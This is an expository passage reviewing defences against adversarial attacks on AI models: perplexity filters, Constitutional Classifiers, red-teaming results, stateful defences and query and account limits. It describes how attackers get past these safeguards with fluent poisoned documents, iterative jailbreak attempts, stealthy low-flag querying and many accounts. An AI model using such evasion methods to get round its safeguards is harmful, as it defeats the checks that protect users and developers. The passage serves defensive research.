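A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. It needs almost no extra computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), attackers who adapted to the filter nearly always passed the plain version, but passed a windowed version, which checks the text in segments, only 20% of the time. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that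 the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter may also reject code, web addresses and mathematics, which have high perplexity too. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey, reports high false positive rates for filters that use perplexity alone.

Fluent attacks can remove or even reverse the perplexity signal. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested documents written to mislead a model that looks up information before it answers. Using perplexity to tell them from clean documents gave an area under the curve of 0.55 on one set of questions, 0.76 on a second and 0.20 on a third, which was about finance. The planted financial documents were more fluent than the real ones, with an average perplexity of 11.4 compared with 20.1.

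Attackers can write fluently because they often don't need to stay close to an original text. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. It can be any text, whereas an adversarial image of a panda has to look like a panda. Trained input classifiers therefore look for forbidden content instead of small changes. Determined attackers have still got past both kinds of filter.

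The best evidence from real use comes from Anthropic, which trains such classifiers for Claude from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's service, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that uses less computing power. Anthropic ran it in the background on live traffic in December 2025, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Its computing overhead was 3.5%, but this was measured relative to the previous classifier system, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 23.7%.

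Live traffic gives a good measure of how rarely the classifiers interfere with ordinary users. The 0.05% refusal rate includes correctly refused attacks, so the rate of false refusals can be no higher. Live traffic can't show what share of attacks the classifiers catch, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. To assess that, Anthropic relied on red-teaming, in which people try to break the system. The red-teamers found no single jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. That is a demanding goal for an attacker, and Anthropic organised the test itself.

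A classifier that judges each prompt separately also lets attackers keep trying prompts until one works. A defence can instead remember earlier prompts, as some image defences remember earlier queries, but *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) concludes that grouping similar prompts does not stop these repeated attempts.

### Which restrictions are realistic

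Secret weights are a realistic assumption for closed commercial models, but not for products built on public models such as CLIP, which anyone can download. Even with a closed model, secrecy helps only if attacks made on other models transfer poorly to it.

Needing many queries restricts attackers who have no good substitute model. How much it hinders them depends on what happens after a query is flagged. Feng and colleagues' estimate of a few dollars covers only the price of the queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that queries a security system classifies as bad can also lead to slower service or a suspended account. Their attacks send 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer bad queries than earlier attacks, but still a few hundred, which *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes as plenty to alert a defender. Reducing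 bad queries can also require far more unflagged ones. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), stealthy attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. At the prices Feng and colleagues quote, each million costs at least $1,000.

None of these studies of query-based attacks measured a live service. They simulated traffic with standard image datasets and inferred costs from price lists, so it remains uncertain how often real users submit near-duplicate images and how quickly a security team would react.

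Limits on accounts are realistic only where new accounts are hard to get. Feng and colleagues tested ordinary attacks against Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector, which bans accounts. The attacks succeeded on at least 98% of images, using an average of between two and 21 accounts per image. Getting that many accounts would be hard at a bank that verifies every customer's identity, but easy at a website that asks only for an email address.
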